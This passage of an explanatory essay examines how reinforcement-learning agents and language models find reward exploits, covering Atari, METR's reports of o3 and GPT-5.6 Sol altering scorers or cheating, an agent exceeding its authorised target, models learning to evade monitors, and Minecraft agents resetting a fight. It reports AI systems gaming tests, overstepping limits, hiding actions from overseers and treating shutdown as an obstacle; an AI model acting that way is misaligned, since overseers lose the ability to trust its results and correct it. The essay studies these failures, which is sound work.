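A sympathetic critic of Turner's wider research programme made this objection in 2022 and expected pretraining, imitation of humans and novelty bonuses to solve many of the exploration failures the argument relies on. Silver and Sutton observe that prior knowledge from human data has made recent systems less reliant on exploration, and they want exploration to become important again.

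On this view, the protection disappears when a system is most useful. If ordinary training is enough for the intended task, nobody uses directed search, and distant exploits stay out of reach. But when the task's goal is as remote as the end of the first level in Montezuma's Revenge, undirected training reaches neither the goal nor the exploits beyond it, so the developers have a strong reason to change the method.

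A defender can reply that search need not make every behaviour equally easy to reach. A demonstration mostly exposes behaviour within a few decisions of the demonstrated route. A novelty bonus is less selective, because it rewards an unfamiliar bug as readily as an unfamiliar room. The rule for choosing where to continue also matters. Go-Explore's best routes avoided the treasure room curse once the search favoured higher levels.

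Developers can therefore direct a search, but only if they know what counts as progress. Ecoffet and colleagues knew that reaching a higher level was better than collecting another thousand gems. In a task without such a clear measure of progress, the search has to rely on the reward, which an exploit also raises.

### Watching for exploits and blocking them

The objections so far concern whether an agent will find an exploit. Even if it does, developers can stop training from reinforcing the exploit. In the racing game Coast Runners, for example, a boat learned to score by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. Byrnes mentions two possible remedies: rewarding the boat for passing checkpoints along the course, or removing the targets that let it score by circling.

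He describes a general cycle in which developers train an agent, watch it, change the reward or environment if it does something unwanted, and train again. In 2022, he made a similar argument against the idea that training inevitably selects for reward hacking. Developers choose the method and can change it when they dislike the result, so the training run is only part of a larger process.

This reply has a good record in Montezuma's Revenge, where researchers dealt with most of the recorded exploits by hand, but it depends on noticing the exploit in time. In the two-action equation, an exploit that gives one extra point and starts with a probability of one in a million takes about a million units of time to reach 1%, and then only 108 more to reach one half. Someone who reviewed 1,000 games at a time would probably not see the exploit until the last thousand or so of those million units.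 A sudden rise in reward would be easier to notice, and the developers could then return to a saved copy of the agent, but an exploit that adds only a little reward would cause no such rise.

Blocking exploits also has a theoretical limit. Each repair produces a new proxy, and Skalse and colleagues showed that a proxy is hackable over all stochastic policies unless it meets very strict conditions. A hackable proxy can still be acceptable if the remaining exploits are too improbable to matter. But a repair that works for today's agent may leave an exploit that is 20 decisions away now and two decisions away after further training.

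Byrnes expects watching and repairing agents to keep working for some time and then fail abruptly. He argues that an agent that plans well enough will treat a shutdown or a correction as another obstacle, and may hide what it is doing until its developers can no longer intervene. His prediction concerns agents more capable than any in the Atari experiments, where developers could stop a game, inspect it and start again.

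## Language models trained by reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

The Atari agents began by pressing buttons more or less at random. Developers also use policy gradients to train language models, whose starting policy comes from training on a vast amount of human writing. The update rule is much the same, but the chance of a first success is very different.

### Starting from human text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next one from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the reward depends on the finished answer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so the reward is usually 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

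Language models still explore by sampling from their own policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, samples several answers to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the update makes the correct answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, just as an agent in Montezuma's Revenge learns nothing from reward before it gets the first key.

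The difference is how often a group of attempts contains a success. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a policy that chose uniformly would write one particular program of 100 tokens about once in 10^470 attempts. A model that has learned from human code might give each of those tokens a probability of 0.9, and would write the program about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.95 per token, it would take about 170 attempts. The real odds are better, because many programs do the same job.

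Undirected sampling from a language model can produce distant behaviour when the long sequence it requires resembles what people write. It still almost never produces a long string of meaningless inputs, such as the button presses behind some game glitches, because nothing in human text makes them likely.

### What training adds to the base model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They compared trained models with their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

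Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is about 92%. Suppose a trained model solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 45%, but its pass@128 is only 50%.

Yue and colleagues consistently found that the trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but that the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

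A lucky guess can give a correct number, so the team read the answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems in one set, the base model solved 24 at least once with valid reasoning, and the trained model solved 23. Guessing therefore does not explain the wide range of problems the base model solved.

Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped only slightly, and raising the randomness of the trained model's output to the base model's level did not close the gap. Training on answers written by a stronger model closed it, and the resulting model clearly beat its base model at every k. Similarly, expert games took an Atari agent past the first level when its own random play could not.

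These results support two premises of the argument about distant exploits: that a policy gradient strengthens only what the agent samples, and that sampling alone seldom goes far beyond the starting policy. They also show that this protection is limited, because training can make a behaviour common even if the base model produces it only once in a few hundred attempts.

The experiments used fairly small models and problems answered in a single turn. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or tasks in which the model acts and observes the result over many turns, might take training further, and leave open whether much longer training would eventually overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can surpass the base model if the problems follow a curriculum, a planned order that usually runs from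 easy to hard. That would fit the Atari evidence, where the backward algorithm made an exponential search manageable by ordering the starting points.

### Exploits in programming tasks

Most of the exploits that researchers have recorded in language models use ordinary programming skills, so they are well within what the base model can already do. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, described many of them in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which focused on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Instead of solving the task, o3 sometimes altered the scoring code or looked for the answer that the scorer would check against.

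METR found such attempts in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. At that rate, 100,000 training attempts would include about 700 examples to reinforce. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run.

One explanation METR offers is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. A model that can see the scorer can find a weakness by reading the code, rather than by chance. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran in different software, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

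The counts are probably too low. METR looked for suspicious runs by examining unusually high scores and by having another model read the record of each run. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cases that the other caught.

METR's tests gave the model no reward, so METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what o3 had learned in training. In one group of tasks, o3 often assumed that the answers to some programming problems were available and wrote code to read them, although none were. Training had apparently reinforced the habit of looking for answers so broadly that o3 did it even where it could not help. This qualifies the premise that a policy gradient strengthens only sampled behaviour. The model must have sampled something like the exploit in training, but the effect extended to tasks it had not seen.

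Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, barely changed how often it planned to exploit the scorer. In 20 runs with each wording, it still planned to do so most of the time. METR knew of only one case in which its human testers, who earned more for better scores, had done anything similar.

#### What happens during training

METR could not observe o3's training, so its tests do not show how the model found its first exploit. *Maco-RL* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it reports exploits that appeared during training. Models learning to repair and write software found finished solutions in their working environment, either in the project's history or in a leftover copy, and used them. The developers removed these solutions and protected the test files from changes.

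These exploits required only a few ordinary commands, and finding them required no novelty bonus. They are evidence against the premise that the most important exploits are distant, at least for programming tasks. They are also examples of developers catching and closing exploits.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model that has had much more reinforcement learning on verifiable problems. Given the same tasks, R1-Zero exploited them substantially more often. This suggests that such training makes exploits more frequent, but the comparison doesn't show whether R1-Zero learned new exploits or more often used ones that V3 already produced occasionally.

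#### Harder tasks, more exploits

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

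| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The model cheated in every attempt at several of the informative long tasks, so discarding those attempts left METR with no data for them. METR also cautions that prompts and task wording affect the cheating rate.

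OpenAI built a test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The drop to 0% suggests that developers can train the behaviour away in situations they have thought of. But this is OpenAI's own test, and a 0% rate on it is little evidence about situations it does not cover.

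Both findings bear on the premise that real training explores without direction. A language model that cannot do a task in the intended way looks for another way to meet the stated criterion instead of varying its moves at random, and this search leads towards exploits.

Training a model against the cheating a monitor catches may also make the cheating harder to detect. METR cites evidence from OpenAI's 2025 work that a model trained not to exploit a task sometimes learned to cheat in ways the monitor had more trouble detecting. METR prefers to use a monitor to find flaws in the scoring code and then repair them, without penalising the model.

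### Games where the exploit is nearer than the goal

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the same problem in small, fully observable grid games. In each game, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping on and off a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty in the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes the penalty.

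The first tests used four large models that had not been trained on the games. The prompt showed the grid and the possible actions but did not explain the aim or the reward. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the short route whether or not a supervisor was there. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

"Reward hacking" is a loose description of the results without training, because a model cannot knowingly game a reward that nobody has described to it. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The thinking model scored more than twice as high without that instruction, so the missing explanation accounts for only part of the problem.

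They then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four and no novelty bonus. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both measures. After training, their observed reward was much higher than their hidden score.

| Game and model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, GPT-5-mini, no training on the game | 9.4 | 12.7 |
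| Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the game | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B models after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini, no training on the game | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B model after training (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B model after training | about 40 | about 25 |

In Boat Race, the models found the back-and-forth loop immediately, and Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never sampled the policy of completing laps. They attribute this to the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid heads for the nearest reward, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that score higher than the rest of their group. If a model completed a lap in 1% of its attempts, only about 4% of groups of four would include a completed lap.

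The result supports the premise that a policy gradient strengthens only sampled behaviour. That gave no protection against the exploit, because it was only a few steps away while the intended behaviour was distant.

None of the remedies Çağatan and Zhao tried worked. Giving credit step by step instead of for the whole game led to the same policies. A prompt that encouraged the model to question the obvious move delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor without preventing it, and a longer memory of past moves did not help. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 had almost no effect, and a weight of 0.1 made the output incoherent. They think randomising single tokens gives the wrong kind of variety, because finding the intended policy takes a sustained commitment to a different plan. Atari agents with an entropy bonus had the same difficulty.

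Poor exploration is probably only part of the explanation. Over 50 steps of Boat Race, the model that completed laps earned 24 points of observed reward, and the trained models earned about 22 from the loop. If a GRPO group had contained both behaviours, training would have favoured laps only slightly. Better exploration can find the intended policy, but training will move the model towards it only if it earns more observed reward than the alternatives.

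These games are tiny, and the 14B runs in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor stopped before fully converging. Çağatan and Zhao say that a similar demonstration with agents that use tools or write code remains to be done.

### Exploits that researchers describe in advance

Some experiments on reward hacking don't test whether models discover ways to cheat on their own. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes ways of cheating in its prompts. The neutral version presents them as things language models have done during reinforcement learning. Other versions ask the model to use them, forbid them, or associate them with dangerously misaligned AI.

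This design can measure how readily a model takes up a known exploit and how much the framing matters, but not how often the model would have found the exploit unaided, because the prompt guides the model to it, as a human recording guided the agent in Montezuma's Revenge. High rates of cheating under such prompts are therefore not evidence against the premise that undirected sampling rarely reaches distant behaviour.

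Outside the laboratory, the distinction between models that were told about an exploit and models that were not is less clear, because language models learn from public text that includes accounts of how earlier systems gamed their tests. A language model may well have read the published list that named the treasure room curse, which an Atari agent could not read. Such a model can find a documented exploit with little exploration, even if the exploit takes many steps to carry out.

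### Exploring by reasoning

An agent can also explore by forming a guess about its environment, testing that guess and writing down the result. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability. The player sees a coloured grid and has a few possible actions, but is given no instructions and is not told the goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the designers ran up to a million random steps on the games to check that they could not easily be solved by chance. Random play could solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for opening levels, which could be easier. At that limit, random play would get through four levels in a row about once in 10^16 attempts. Ten members of the public also tried each game, and at least two had to finish it unaided.

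A player's score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a good human solution and a is the number the player used. A player who uses twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Ten times as many would score 1%, but the foundation stops a model after five times the human number. Blind search therefore scores almost nothing even when it succeeds.

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects the model to the games and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. With another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

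Much of the difference came from memory. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness, depending on how long it reasoned, but at least 96.7% at every setting when it kept its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

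This is directed exploration, with the model's own notes as the record. Astra's notes listed object positions, the rules it had worked out and the steps it planned. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote simulations of individual games and programs to search them. It could then try moves in these simulations, which served a similar purpose to Go-Explore's stored game states but didn't need access to the emulator.

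The premise that real training explores without direction needs qualifying for language models trained by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient methods still sample at random, but a single sample can now contain an entire directed search. If that search finds an exploit that earns reward, the update can reinforce the exploit.

ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* also warns that a developer could prepare a model on many similar games. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes this harder, but the scores alone cannot show how much of Astra's skill came from related training.

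### Finishing Minecraft

Minecraft has a much longer chain of steps. Players start in a randomly generated world of blocks and usually count the game as finished when they kill the Ender Dragon. That requires making tools, collecting rare items in a second world, finding an underground stronghold and destroying ten crystals that heal the dragon.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. Four agents based on a general-purpose model received one instruction, to defeat the dragon, and controlled their characters by writing short programs. They wrote 2,783 programs and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

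They also died 605 times, about once every three minutes. The game revives dead players, so a death cost time and equipment but did not end the attempt. According to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026), the agents kept shared notes on tricks and faults to avoid repeating mistakes. About eight hours into the final fight, one agent worked out that it could climb to the crystals on stacked blocks of dirt and break them by hand. The team destroyed all ten in less than five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

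A year earlier, models needed more help. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025 with the help of its developer's software, which kept a text map of the ground the model had explored, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*. The Minecraft agents kept their own records.

The run is good evidence that a language model can pursue a distant goal without rewards along the way, but weaker evidence that it can make discoveries in an unfamiliar environment. The model already knew Minecraft from its training data, and a single run gives no success rate, as Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) notes. The game was set to Easy, and the control software supplied the positions of blocks and creatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*.

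An agent without human data to learn from gets less far. Google DeepMind's Dreamer, one such agent, needed nine days of play to learn to mine a diamond in Minecraft, according to Shibu's *Google's AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft* (2025). In May 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan still called efficient autonomous exploration a major unsolved problem, which they addressed by searching from stored states.

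The Minecraft agents also found at least one method that the game's designers presumably did not intend. At one point the dragon became stuck in part of its attack. The gaming site PlayGround.ru reports in *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft* that the agents noticed this in the game's data. All four then jumped into the void so that the game would unload the dragon's world and restart the fight.

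If the account is accurate, this is a clear case against the premise that undirected sampling almost never produces distant behaviour, at least for models that can reason about how a system works. Chance would hardly ever produce four deliberate deaths timed to reset a fight, and no reward led up to them. The trick served the researchers' goal, but an agent that reasons the same way about its own scoring system could reach an exploit just as far from ordinary play.
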